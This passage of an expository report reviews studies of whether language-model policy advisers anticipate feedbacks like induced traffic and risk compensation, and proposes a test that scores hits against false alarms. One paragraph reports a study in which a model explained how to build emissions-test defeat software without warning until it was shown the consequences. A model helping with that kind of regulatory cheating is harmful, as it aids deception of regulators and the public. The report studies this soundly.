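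The researchers also tested whether language models could help forecast daily activity. They built an agent-based model, a simulation in which groups of users return, write notes and respond to what others do. The language models proposed how each rule change would alter this behaviour, and the researchers adjusted the simulation's settings to fit the first 10 or 30 days after the change. The simulation then forecast the next 20 or 60 days.

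The forecasts were poor. Their average correlation with actual daily activity ranged from −0.10 to 0.16, depending on the language model and the measure, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. For submissions, the average error was 16 to 20 notes a day, while the whole archive averages about 40. Some of this mismatch matters less than it seems to, because the simulation produces smooth curves while real activity varies sharply from day to day, and a planner who needs a monthly total may not care which days were busy. The errors also depend on how the researchers built the simulation. The published scores compare the four versions only with one another, so it is unclear whether any of them was more accurate than assuming that last week's activity would continue.

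Neither Weibo test measures f, because nobody knows what the direct effect of each rule change would have been. The direction questions also give no credit for reasoning. A forecaster who expected payments to attract new writers and one who expected existing writers to post twice as often would both be marked correct for answering that submissions would rise. Weibo would need to know which forecaster was right before deciding how to change the payments.

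## Can AI map feedback loops and use them in its recommendations?

An adviser can forecast a policy's effect correctly without knowing what causes it, but it needs to know the cause to suggest improvements. For example, a planner who understands that new lanes fill up because trips become quicker might think of adding a toll. System dynamics, which the American engineer Jay Forrester founded at MIT in the 1950s, is a way of writing such mechanisms down. Its practitioners draw the feedback loops through which a change affects itself, then often turn the drawing into equations and run a simulation.

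Forrester and John Sterman, who later led the field at MIT, argued that people are bad at predicting even simple systems with loops and delays. In a 1989 experiment, Sterman had people run a simulated supply chain for beer, where each player ordered from the next one up. Customer demand rose once and then stayed constant. But deliveries took weeks, and players kept ordering more because they paid too little attention to the beer already on its way. They ran out of stock, then had far too much, and their costs averaged about ten times the lowest achievable. If officials make similar mistakes, a tool that traces loops better than they do could help them.

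### The road loop as a diagram

A causal loop diagram consists of variables joined by signed arrows. A plus sign means that when the first variable rises, the second rises too, and when the first falls, the second falls. A minus sign means that they move in opposite directions. A widened road needs three arrows:

- lanes → travel time (−)
- travel time → driving (−)
- driving → travel time (+)

The second and third arrows form a loop. When travel time falls, people drive more, and the extra driving pushes travel time back up. Modellers call a loop that counteracts a change "balancing" and one that amplifies it "reinforcing". A loop with an odd number of minus signs is balancing. *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (2020) gives a lending example of each. In the reinforcing loop, borrowers who repay their loans get better credit scores and so more loans to repay. In the balancing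 loop, borrowers who default get worse scores and so fewer loans to default on.

Roads can have a reinforcing loop too. More driving leads voters to demand more lanes (+), the government builds them (+), the new lanes cut travel times (−), and shorter travel times lead people to drive more (−). The two minus signs cancel, so the loop reinforces itself, and a region's roads and traffic can keep growing together for decades.

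The diagram doesn't show how large a feedback is, because its signs are the same whether drivers cancel 5% or 95% of the time saved. It can still rule out some outcomes. On the single road discussed earlier, f was ab/(1 + ab), which is always below 1, so the balancing loop can cancel nearly all of the time saving but can't by itself make trips slower than they were before the widening. An adviser that predicts backfire needs another arrow to explain it, such as a bus company cutting services because its passengers have switched to driving.

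### Turning text into arrows

People usually need training to draw these diagrams well, but language models can produce them from a written description. *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* (Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 language models using sd-ai, an open-source project that sends a user's text to a model and gets back a list of variables and signed arrows.

In 24 of the tests, the models had to read sentences about cause and effect and draw the relationships as arrows. The researchers used made-up nouns so that the models couldn't rely on what they already knew. For example, a model might read that more blorks lead to fewer glins, and have to draw an arrow from blorks to glins with a minus sign. The hardest tests had five overlapping loops. Another 18 tests measured how well the models followed instructions. The models had to explain the American Revolutionary War or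 road rage through feedback loops, with requirements such as at least eight loops or no more than five variables.

In March 2025, GPT-4.5 and o1 passed all 24 translation tests, but the average for all 11 models was only about 50%. GPT-4o found every arrow but failed 14 tests, all because it used a minus sign when fewer of one thing meant fewer of another. The sign should have been a plus, since the two move together. Schoenberg and colleagues say this notation often confuses students too.

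The models passed two-thirds of the instruction tests. Of their 66 failures, 40 were diagrams with too few loops. Six of the 18 tests set a minimum number of loops, and the models fell short of it about 60% of the time. Schoenberg and colleagues had already changed their prompt to stress feedback, after noticing that models tended to draw long chains of causes that never looped back. An AI adviser that did the same might write that a wider road shortens trips, which helps businesses, which creates jobs, without considering how those changes affect traffic on the road.

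But counting loops is a crude measure. A model could pass with eight far-fetched explanations of road rage, because these tests don't check whether the loops exist in the real world.

### Newer models

Leitch (2026), in *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants*, ran newer models through 53 tests. Besides translation and instructions, these included eight in which a model had to add to an existing diagram without losing any of it. Three more tested second-order causal reasoning, such as telling a direct effect from one that arises through a feedback. The cloud models, which companies run on their own servers, passed between 75% and 89% of the tests. These are the results for five of them:

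| Model | Translation (of 24) | Instructions (of 18) | Updating (of 8) | Causal reasoning (of 3) | Total (of 53) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24 | 15 | 7 | 1 | 47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 13 | 8 | 0 | 45 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23 | 13 | 8 | 0 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21 | 16 | 6 | 0 | 43 |
| o4-mini | 23 | 14 | 1 | 2 | 40 |

The newer models were more likely to draw too much than too little. Cloud models passed 83% of the instruction tests that set a minimum, but they added unwanted links in 33% of those that set a maximum. When updating diagrams, large models that Leitch ran on a desktop computer also dropped existing arrows. They invented new ones to close loops that the text only hinted at, which could cause false alarms in policy advice.

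No model passed more than two of the three causal reasoning tests, and the eight cloud models in Leitch's ranking together passed only 5 out of 24 attempts. Leitch suggests that most current models can't keep track of loops well enough for these tasks, but also warns that three tests are too few for firm conclusions. A model that could answer half of all such questions would still fail all three about one time in eight. Because every model faced the same three questions, one badly written question would lower every model's score.

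### Loops that the text leaves out

A model can translate a document perfectly and still miss the feedback that matters. Suppose a road plan says only that a new lane will cut the average trip from 20 minutes to 16.7. The correct translation is one arrow, from lanes to travel time. To warn about induced traffic, a model has to add the arrow from travel time to driving from its own knowledge. The tests with made-up nouns can't measure this ability, because there is no background knowledge about those nouns to draw on, and a model that added an arrow missing from the text would fail.

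Official documents sometimes leave out feedback loops. Two of the five Californian environmental reviews described earlier didn't discuss induced travel. An AI tool that accurately diagrammed those two reviews would have reproduced the omission, and the diagrams might have looked more authoritative than the reviews themselves.

Leitch's results give a small hint about how models handle gaps in a text. The hardest translation test for the models involved a cause that worked through a step the text only implied. Three cloud models passed all 24 translation tests, including this one. But filling in a step between two things a text mentions is probably easier than thinking of a response it doesn't mention.

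Feedback loops that a model adds are also harder to grade than loops it finds in a text. Leitch could compare each diagram with an answer key because the text determined the answer. When a model adds a loop, the grader needs outside evidence that the loop exists and is large enough to matter. Researchers have that evidence for new interstate lanes, but not for most social policies.

### A benchmark of second-order effects

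Shu (2026), in *Second-Order Policy Effects as State Transitions*, comes closer to testing this. Shu's benchmark contains 96 real policies in eight areas, from energy and housing to transport and migration. For each one, Shu provides ratings of the direct benefit, the government's capacity to carry the policy out, and seven risks:

- organised interests capturing the policy
- people gaming the rules
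- paperwork or costs shifting onto others
- backlash or other instability
- uncertainty
- irreversibility
- unfair distribution of costs and benefits

Each policy also has a "correct" response, which is to implement, modify, pilot or block it. Each response is correct for 24 policies, so a method that always recommends a pilot is right 25% of the time.

The overall score is

Q = 0.42R + 0.34M + 0.14E + 0.10B

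where R is the share of side effects that a method identifies, M gives partial credit for recommending something close to the correct response, E is the share of exactly correct responses, and B is a measure that Shu calls burden-control efficiency. The main results were:

| Method | Q | Side effects identified (R) | Exact response (E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shu's side-effect simulator | 0.945 | 97.5% | 87.5% |
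| Causal-loop method | 0.879 | 78.5% | 94.8% |
| Risk register | 0.838 | 84.8% | 67.7% |
| "Generic LLM critique" | 0.770 | 66.3% | 75.0% |
| Cost-benefit analysis | 0.683 | 50.8% | 70.8% |

The simulator scored 0.066 points higher than the causal-loop method, entirely because it identified more side effects. Its advantage on R, which measures this, added 0.08 points (0.42 × 0.19), but the causal-loop method offset some of that by being better at choosing what to do.

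Shu doesn't appear to have run a language model. The article names none, and a program generates every method's answers by applying fixed rules to the table of ratings. The 0.770 is therefore the score of a rule that stands in for a language model's critique, so these scores don't show that AI systems are worse than the simulator at anticipating feedbacks.

The simulator also has a large advantage over any real adviser because it reads the ratings. If a policy's row in the table gives it a high risk of gaming, the simulator doesn't have to work out that people will game it. A new policy that an official asks about has no such row. Shu removed one obvious flaw by keeping the simulator from reading the correct response. But the ratings, the rules and the correct responses all come from the same project, so a high score mostly shows that they are consistent with each other. Shu acknowledges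 that no independent experts checked the ratings.

Another of Shu's checks shows why identifying side effects isn't enough. Shu listed which of the seven risks were most important for each policy. The simulator found every important risk by naming all seven each time, so only 42% of its warnings were correct. A program that printed the same seven risks for every policy would do equally well. When Shu limited the simulator to its top two risks, 79% of its warnings were correct, but it found only 74% of the important risks.

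### Homelessness policies in a simulated Barcelona

Le Coz, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Would an LLM Do?*, tested language models' recommendations in a simulation. They created 170 scenarios about homelessness, most set in Barcelona, Johannesburg, Macau or South Bend, Indiana. In each one, a charity has to choose between four policies. Experts on three of the cities ranked the options for 20 scenarios each.

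GPT-4.1 chose the same policy as the local expert in five of ten Johannesburg scenarios and six of ten in South Bend, when guessing would match two or three. It tended to put immediate safety first, while the experts more often favoured training, participation and community ties. In a Johannesburg scenario about an open-air drug scene, the expert chose more policing and GPT-4.1 chose a supervised place to take drugs. The experts often disagreed with each other too. Two of them ranked the policies for the same ten general scenarios and had the same first choice in only four. Agreement with an expert is therefore weak evidence that a policy would work. GPT-4.1 also wrote most of the scenarios, which may have made its own choices look more natural.

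Le Coz and colleagues then simulated three Barcelona scenarios in which GPT-4.1 and the expert disagreed. They used an agent-based model with 80 simulated people over about two months. Each hour, every person chooses one of 11 actions, such as begging, going to hospital or visiting a reception centre, depending on how well it would meet their needs. A table sets how much each action satisfies each of 14 needs, from food to friendship. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, adjusted the table to reflect each policy.

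The simulation can represent people changing how they spend their time. If a policy makes the reception centre more useful, people go there more often and do less of something else. This might explain why two of the experts' three policies raised people's sense of safety but lowered their sense of belonging. GPT-4.1's policies raised the average for every type of need in all three scenarios, so Le Coz and colleagues suggest that these policies may meet needs better overall. But in one scenario the experts' policy and GPT-4.1's differed by no more than 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. The published significance tests also compare each policy with no policy, not with the other.

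The simulation as described contains no rents, landlords or people moving to the city, so it can't represent the feedbacks that would probably matter most for housing. The first scenario includes an option to give out 600 rent vouchers, with a warning that this assumes landlords can absorb the extra demand without rents rising. If the vouchers housed 600 people but higher rents pushed 150 others out of their homes, f would be 0.25. The simulation would leave out those 150 people however long it ran.

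DeepSeek-R1's instructions also made it hard for a policy to have no effect, because they required the model to identify the needs that the policy would improve most and to make at least two changes to the table, usually of 0.01 to 0.03. The results therefore depend heavily on one language model's guesses about each policy's direct effects. They are weak evidence of whether GPT-4.1's recommendations accounted for how people would respond to them.

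### Letting another model supply the feedback

Researchers can also connect a language model to a simulation that already includes the feedback. In *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025), language-model agents vote on transit policies, while a separate travel demand model calculates how congestion responds. This approach suits questions that a specialist model can answer, but the forecast will be only as accurate as that model, and the Californian traffic models often left out much of the induced traffic.

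Zeng, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the opportunities and challenges of using large language models*, had GPT-4 set a tax in a simulation of European land use. It had to keep meat production near a target while demand for meat grew, and it had data on how far production had missed the target after earlier tax changes. GPT-4 did better than no tax but worse than the best sequence of taxes an optimisation program could find. Of the GPT-4 versions, those that learned from experience did best, often by raising the tax in small steps.

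This tests whether a model can correct a policy after the feedback has appeared, which is useful for a tax that a government can change every year. But a government can't easily remove a motorway lane after it fills with traffic, so the adviser has to anticipate that traffic before construction starts.

### Do models mention feedbacks without being asked?

No published test appears to have measured whether language models' policy advice covers rebound effects or induced demand when the user doesn't ask about them. This is a serious gap because officials who don't know to ask about these effects most need the warning.

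In the existing evidence, the prompt usually tells the AI what to look for. *Welsh Politics, M4, Induced Demand…and AI* reports that an AI tool, asked to summarise the latest research on induced demand, concluded that building roads can't solve urban congestion by itself. The answer was reasonable, but someone who asks about "induced demand" already knows about the problem. *DiscernBench* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle requests in institutions, includes a prompt that tells the model to judge whether granting a request would cause hidden harm later.

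Models can reason well about chains of causes when asked directly. Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, gave 18 models 21 prompts and found that the largest models often got perfect scores for this skill. However, the study used only a few prompts for each skill, and Claude Opus 4.1 marked all the answers, including its own. The same models differed widely in whether they would correct a user's false premise, which an adviser may need to do if an official assumes that traffic will stay the same.

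*Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied a more similar problem. It tested how often models identified the danger in 100 requests that look harmless but could lead to indirect harm if someone acted on the answer. The models were asked to classify the requests, so the task itself told them to look for harm. The test also appears to include no safe requests. If so, a model could get full marks by flagging every request.

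One of Sun and colleagues' examples does involve an ordinary request for help. An engineering team wanted software to detect an emissions test and adjust the engine to pass it, as Volkswagen's did, but the researchers left out the company's name. The model explained how to build it and gave no warning. It objected only after the researchers showed it a simulated chain of consequences, including an investigation and public outrage. This is a single case with an older model, and the danger was getting caught cheating, not feedback from a successful policy.

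Two studies examined what models recommend, but neither reports how often the models mentioned rebound. *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (2025) compared recommendations from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 with those in ten research papers on social security in China. It concluded that the models disregarded practical constraints such as conflicting interests and barriers to implementation. The Daily Climate's *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action* describes a study in which researchers asked four chatbots about nine environmental problems. The chatbots mostly suggested modest changes and emphasised what governments should do. Researchers could measure how often models warn about rebound unprompted by counting the warnings in answers like these.

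Current models probably know enough to give such a warning, since much has been published about rebound and induced traffic. But knowing about induced traffic didn't ensure that the Californian planners mentioned it. Models might also warn of too many feedbacks, since Leitch often found them adding links that nobody had asked for.

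## How to test an adviser for missed feedbacks and false alarms

Critics warned that reforms defeat themselves long before AI advisers existed. Hirschman (1988), in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, called this argument the "perversity thesis". People who make it claim that a policy will produce the opposite of what the reformers want, not just fall short or have side effects. This means they think the feedback fraction, f, is above 1.

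Hirschman, an economist, found the argument in attacks on the French Revolution, on wider voting rights and on the welfare state. Critics of England's old Poor Laws, for example, said that relief for the poor encouraged idleness and so created more poverty. In 1834 Parliament replaced the old system with relief in workhouses, where conditions were harsh enough to deter applicants. Hirschman thought the resulting misery showed that there were worse things than the idleness the critics feared. He also checked the historical record of a 1936 Colombian land reform, which most local accounts said had backfired because landowners evicted their tenants, and concluded that the law had done a fair amount of good.

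Hirschman accepts that policies sometimes backfire, but he thinks a feedback usually cancels only part of the benefit. One reason he gives is that governments repeatedly adjust their policies and can correct those that go wrong. That is more plausible for welfare payments than for motorways. He relies on examples and doesn't count how often policies backfire.

Hirschman also criticized Jay Forrester, the founder of system dynamics, who wrote in a 1971 article that the human mind is poorly suited to understanding social systems. Hirschman called the article "intellectual terrorism" and complained that it left only computer specialists able to judge a policy. An AI adviser could put officials in a similar position if it warned of complex feedbacks without giving a mechanism and a number they could check.

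Critics now often phrase the argument as a warning about "unintended consequences". *From Invisible Hands to Perversity* (Faust, 2025) found that the phrase appeared more than 1,000 times in each of the two US Congresses between 2007 and 2010, compared with fewer than 100 per Congress until the 1990s. Both parties used it, though Faust thinks conservatives and business representatives used it most consistently, to oppose progressive reforms. Faust says the value of such a warning depends largely on evidence about the particular policy. Language models learn from text that contains many such warnings, so they may repeat them even where the evidence is weak.

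### Do safety measures make people careless?

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the American car safety rules of the 1960s, which required seat belts and other devices, had not reduced road deaths. He thought drivers who felt safer drove less carefully, so crashes became less deadly but more frequent. Researchers call this response risk compensation. His result implies an f of about 1. In Peltzman and Strong's interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman calls the study "a primitive piece of work", but says his critics accept the basic theory and disagree about the size of the response.

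*The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) tested the theory that seat belts make drivers reckless, using laws that American states adopted at different times. A driver's belt doesn't protect people outside the car, so if the theory is right, more pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists should die when more drivers wear belts. People are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, which could make belts look harmful, so the study used only the changes in belt use that the laws caused. It found that belts reduced deaths among car occupants and had no statistically significant effect on deaths among other people. Raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save about 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year.

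That doesn't prove that f was zero. About 35,000 occupants and 5,000 other people died on American roads each year. If careless driving raised everyone's risk by 5%, it would add 1,750 deaths among occupants and 250 among other people, and the 250 could be hard to detect. The estimate of lives saved already accounts for any extra deaths among occupants, so the case for belts is much stronger than the case for ignoring risk compensation.

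Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, extended the data to 2019. Laws that let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt reduced occupant deaths by 5–9%. In most of their tests, they found no effect on people outside cars. But when they gave populous states more weight, three of four tests showed more deaths among those people after states strengthened an existing belt law. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some risk compensation, but a much larger direct effect from the safety devices.

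During the covid pandemic, some worried that face masks would make people careless about keeping their distance. In *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues (2023) had experimenters ask pedestrians for directions on the streets of Paris, in more than 4,500 encounters. The experimenter stood a metre away, with or without a mask, and a colleague recorded how close the pedestrian came. Pedestrians came 1–4 cm closer when the experimenter wore a mask.

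Aranguren and colleagues then put their results into a model of infection risk, using assumptions deliberately unfavourable to masks. In the model, a mask only halved the risk at any given distance and people came 15 cm closer, but masks still reduced infection risk. The researchers had to assume how quickly risk falls with distance, so the model doesn't give a precise f, but it suggests that backfire through this route is unlikely.

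False alarms about risk compensation can delay useful measures. *Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?* (2020), an article in the BMJ, cites reviews that found little or no sign of it for cycle helmets, ski helmets, vaccination against the virus that causes cervical cancer, or drugs and circumcision to prevent HIV. It concludes that the idea of risk compensation seems a greater threat to public health than risk compensation itself. That may be too confident, because people in some of the HIV drug trials didn't know whether they were protected and so had less reason to change their behaviour, as von Schreeb, Pedersen and colleagues point out in *Questioning risk compensation* (2024).

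### When a feedback is worth modelling

A feedback is worth modelling when its plausible range includes a value that would change the decision. Suppose option A saves 100 × (1 − f) units of energy, where f is the fraction of savings lost to rebound, and option B saves 60 units for the same cost. A is better if f is below 0.4. If f is plausibly between 0.1 and 0.3, an adviser can recommend A and mention the feedback in a sentence. If the range is 0.2 to 0.7, the adviser needs a better estimate before recommending either.

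British officials already use this idea for other uncertainties. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) defines a "switching value" as the value at which an option stops being worth the money. Its example is a project with benefits of £3.54 million and costs of about £2.96 million. If equipment costs were 40% higher than forecast, the benefits would still exceed the costs by £432,000, so uncertainty about equipment shouldn't affect the decision. The Treasury doesn't calculate a switching value for f, but on its figures it would be about 16%. If a feedback cancelled more than that share of the benefits, the project would make a loss, so an adviser should check even a modest feedback in this case.

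If both options have feedbacks, the difference between those feedbacks matters most. Two insulation schemes with the same f keep the same ranking at any value of f below 1. An official deciding how many power stations to build still needs to know f, because it changes how much electricity people will use. The comparison should also count any extra warmth that the official values as a benefit.

Even a feedback that could change the choice may not be worth modelling in detail. Suppose f for option A is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5. A then has a one in four chance of saving less than B, with an average shortfall of 5 units when it does. Knowing f exactly would therefore add, on average, only 1.25 units to the 70 that A is expected to save, so a quick estimate would usually be enough.

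### A proposed test

The test described here is a proposal, and nobody appears to have run it. Evaluators would write pairs of similar cases, one with a large feedback and one with a negligible feedback. They would fix the thresholds in advance, perhaps counting an f above 0.3 as large and one below 0.05 as negligible. Some possible pairs are:

| Policy | Large feedback | Negligible feedback |
|---|---|---|
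| Subsidies for new appliances | Air conditioners, where families have been rationing their cooling | Refrigerators, which run all day anyway |
| A new motorway lane | A road that jams every morning | A quiet road, where the lane makes trips no quicker |
| Child vaccination, where women have about two births each | Population in 30 years | Children starting school in the next four years, who have already been born |
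| Job coaching | A town with few vacancies | A town where employers can't fill their vacancies |

Because each pair covers a single subject, an adviser can't score well just by associating roads or appliances with feedback.

The first prompt would ask for advice as an official might, without mentioning feedback. It could describe a hot city that can afford to subsidise either efficient air conditioners or efficient street lights, and ask which would save more electricity over ten years. The description has to include the facts that determine f, such as how many families leave their air conditioners off to save money. Each adviser should answer several differently worded versions of the question, because a single answer may be unrepresentative.

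Evaluators would then score five things:

| Measure | What the adviser has to do |
|---|---|
| Mention | Identify the feedback and judge whether it is large enough to matter |
| Direction | State whether it reduces, increases or reverses the policy's effect |
| Size | Estimate f, with a range that has an 80% chance of containing the true value |
| Timing | Estimate f after one year and after ten |
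| Recommendation | Choose the option that is best at the true value of f |

Testers should ask for f and its range only after the adviser has made its recommendation, since asking earlier would give away the purpose of the test. They should count a statement as a warning only if the adviser judges the feedback large enough to matter. A stock sentence saying that rebound effects are possible shouldn't count, because an adviser could add it to every answer. An adviser that explains why refrigerators have almost no rebound has mentioned the feedback without raising a false alarm.

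Changing the rival option shows whether the adviser uses its forecast. Suppose the air conditioners would save 100 units without any feedback, and f is 0.5, so they save 50. The adviser should prefer street lights if they save 60 units, and the air conditioners if the street lights save only 40. If it chooses the air conditioners both times, the rebound has had no effect on its recommendation, even if it described the rebound well.

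### Scoring hits and false alarms

The hit rate is the share of large feedbacks that the adviser warns about, and the false alarm rate is the share of negligible feedbacks that it warns about. Subtracting the false alarm rate from the hit rate gives the score:

| Adviser | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always warns | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Never warns | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Warns at random half the time | 50% | 50% | 0 |
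| Usually right | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
| Always right | 100% | 0% | 1 |

A small test can't measure this score precisely. With 20 pairs, an adviser that scored 0.6 could plausibly have a true score from about 0.35 to 0.85. With 100 pairs, the range would be roughly 0.5 to 0.7.

The score also gives equal weight to hits and false alarms, which may not suit every decision. Suppose an official's projects involve 100 possible feedbacks, 20 of which matter. The adviser that is usually right would give 16 correct warnings and 16 false alarms. The adviser that always warns would catch all 20 but raise 80 false alarms. That is four more real feedbacks caught and 64 more false alarms, so constant warnings are better only if missing a feedback is more than 16 times as bad as checking a false alarm. This is probably not true for small grants, but it could well be true for a motorway that costs billions,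 which helps to justify California's broad rule for new highway lanes.

Forecasts of size need a separate score that rewards narrow ranges but penalises misses. One standard score for 80% ranges is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which it misses the true value, so lower scores are better. If f is really 0.4, a forecast of 0.3 to 0.5 scores 0.2. A forecast of 0 to 1 is correct but nearly useless, and scores 1. A forecast of 0.5 to 0.6 is narrow but wrong, and scores 0.1 + (10 × 0.1), or 1.1.

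### Does the adviser lack knowledge, or fail to use it?

Evaluators would repeat every case with a second prompt that asks whether people's responses will reduce the policy's effect, increase it or make no noticeable difference. An adviser that fails the first prompt and passes the second has the knowledge but doesn't use it unasked. However, asking about feedbacks may also make an adviser warn about everything, so the evaluators have to compare false alarms as well as hits. These three invented advisers give identical results on the first prompt:

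| Adviser | Hits and false alarms, unasked | Score | Hits and false alarms, when asked | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows but doesn't mention it | 40%, 10% | 0.3 | 90%, 15% | 0.75 |
| Warns more freely when asked | 40%, 10% | 0.3 | 90%, 60% | 0.3 |
| Lacks the knowledge | 40%, 10% | 0.3 | 45%, 15% | 0.3 |

The adviser that warns more freely is no better at telling large feedbacks from negligible ones when asked, but evaluators who looked only at hits would think it knew as much as the adviser whose score rises to 0.75.

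A third prompt could tell the adviser what f is and ask it to choose between the options. An adviser that still chooses wrongly has trouble using a forecast, so teaching it more about rebound or induced traffic probably wouldn't help.

### Cases the model may have memorised

The Mexican air conditioners and the Katy Freeway are probably in most models' training data, so a correct answer might come from memory. Evaluators should include results that first became public after a model's training ended, as Vivalt did, and report those scores separately. There may not be many such results, because most new trials measure only partial effects. If the adviser can search the web, evaluators also have to block any page that reveals the result.

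Evaluators could also change the facts in familiar cases, for example by moving the Mexican programme to an invented city where families already keep their homes as cool as they want. Because f has no measured value there, they should score only whether the adviser lowers its estimate of f.

Some test cases should include an apparent feedback that may have another explanation. Von Schreeb and colleagues studied 1,326 people in and around Copenhagen who started taking a drug that prevents HIV. Their rate of other sexually transmitted infections was 35 per 100 person-years before they started the drug and 81 while taking it. After adjusting for age and more frequent testing, the researchers found an increase of 35%. But infections had begun to rise 10 to 20 weeks before people started the drug, which suggests that they sought it when they were already taking more risks.

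That explanation isn't certain either. A recent infection was one way to qualify for the drug, which could have raised the number of infections recorded just before people started taking it. When the researchers left out the six months before people started, the adjusted increase was 91%. A good adviser would explain this uncertainty instead of attributing the whole rise to the drug, and would point out that these infections are a different outcome from the HIV cases the drug prevents.

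### Disputed answers

Some feedbacks have no agreed answer to test an adviser against. Millest, Saeed and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours*, reviewed 47 papers and found no consistent evidence for or against risk compensation. In 10 of 13 laboratory experiments, people kept less distance from someone wearing a mask, but in five of six field experiments they kept the same distance or more, which makes the Paris result unusual.

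The answer can also depend on which behaviour researchers measure. *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Yan, Bayham and colleagues, 2021) used phone location data and found that Americans spent 11–24 fewer minutes at home after mask orders and went to restaurants more. The study couldn't determine whether this increased or reduced infections overall. A test item that asked only how far apart people stood would miss this change in behaviour.

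A study may also be unable to detect a feedback that exists. *COVID-19 vaccination, risk-compensatory behaviours, and contacts in the UK* reports that people's behaviour was unrelated to their own vaccination, but that they took more risks when vaccination was rising in the wider population. Comparing vaccinated with unvaccinated people would miss this population-wide effect, just as a trial within one town can miss competition for jobs. Evaluators should base their answers on studies that could have found the feedback if it existed.

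Evaluators should score hits and false alarms only on cases where all the credible estimates fall on the same side of the threshold. Seat belts would not qualify as a case of negligible feedback. *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data* notes that most tests of car safety policies have found some offsetting behaviour, although those tests used national or other aggregate data. Seat belts would still be a good test of whether an adviser wrongly predicts backfire. Where experts disagree about the size of a feedback, evaluators should mark down an adviser that gives a narrow range.

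The people who decide which cases qualify should include researchers from different sides of the disputes, and none of them should have seen the models' answers. The cases should include warnings that appeal to different political camps, such as warnings about welfare payments and about new roads. If an adviser raises far more false alarms about welfare than about roads, it may be repeating the rhetoric Hirschman described.

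### Comparison with human analysts

Evaluators should give experienced analysts the same cases as the adviser, with the same search tools and without revealing the purpose of the test. An adviser that scored 0.4 would be disappointing if the analysts scored 0.8, but useful if they scored 0.2. Graders shouldn't know whether a person or a model wrote each answer. Since they might recognise a model's style, someone should first put all the answers into a standard form that records the warning, the forecast and the recommendation.

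The analysts should include both specialists and generalists, because an adviser could do worse than a transport economist and still help an official who has never heard of induced traffic.

Testing the official and the adviser together would be even more informative. Evaluators could randomly give half of a group of officials an AI adviser, let the others work as usual, and compare the two groups' decisions. An adviser with a good score might make little difference if officials ignored its warnings after a few false alarms. It could even make decisions worse if officials stopped looking for feedbacks themselves and trusted the adviser to mention any that mattered.

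## Training an adviser to anticipate feedbacks

An adviser that misses important feedbacks may know about them and not mention them, or it may have no idea how large they are. Its developers can try four remedies:

| Route | How it works | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or checklists | Text added to each request tells the adviser to look for feedbacks | A model that can already reason about them |
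| Fine-tuning on documented cases | Extra training adjusts the model to reproduce known answers | Many cases with reliable answers |
| Reinforcement learning on forecasts | The model makes forecasts, and training favours the kind that score well | Outcomes that arrive soon enough to score |
| External calculators or simulations | The adviser runs a separate program and uses the result | A program that includes the right feedbacks |

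### Instructions and checklists

A checklist is the easiest remedy. An agency could end every request with a few questions, such as what the policy makes cheaper, who will respond, and whether the response could change the choice. In tests by He, models predicted more accurately when asked to list mechanisms first. Officials can also read and correct a checklist, which they can't do with the numbers inside a model.

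But a model may not be good enough to use the guidance, as a study of Chinese pensions shows. China's flexible workers, who have no formal employer, can join a cheap residents' pension, join a more generous employees' scheme and pay the whole contribution themselves, or join neither. In *Can Large Language Models Anticipate Behavioral Responses to Social Policies?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built FlexPension-LLM to predict which option each worker had chosen. They used a 2019 survey of 15,672 of these workers and set aside 2,350 for testing.

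The ordinary prompt described a worker's income, family, assets and past contributions. Li and colleagues added the pension rules of the worker's home province and three calculated figures. Two measured affordability as a scheme's minimum contribution divided by the worker's resources, and the third was the share of household income that already came from pensions. In Beijing, for example, the residents' minimum was 940 yuan a year, or 1% of the resources of someone with 94,000 yuan. In the prompt, anything below 1% counted as affordable.

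With these additions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 246 errors on the test instead of 468. The additions barely helped Qwen 3.5, a smaller model that anyone can download.

### What fine-tuning added

Li and colleagues then used Claude to train Qwen. Claude predicted the choices of the other 13,322 workers and explained each prediction. It was right 89% of the time, and those explanations became training examples. When Claude was wrong, the researchers gave it the correct answer and had it write a new explanation. Fine-tuning Qwen on both sets of explanations produced FlexPension-LLM and cut Qwen's errors from 698 to 218.

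The main score below runs from 0 to 1 and gives 60% of the weight to whether a worker joined a pension and 40% to which scheme they joined:

| Model | Test from the same survey | Average on four other surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before fine-tuning | 0.787 | 0.638 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.921 | 0.695 |
| FlexPension-LLM | 0.932 | 0.755 |
| Fine-tuned without the rewritten explanations | 0.935 | 0.738 |
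| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.937 | 0.772 |

The rewritten explanations made no clear difference. Most of Qwen's gain seems to have come from training on correct answers, and a quarter of the training data was enough to reach a score of 0.920. Claude had no extra training, and its gain came from the additions to the prompt.

Another risk is that explanations written to fit a known answer may teach a model to justify answers convincingly without teaching it how to reach them. Experts trusted FlexPension-LLM's explanations more often than Claude's or untrained Qwen's, but that doesn't show the explanations describe what causes people to enrol.

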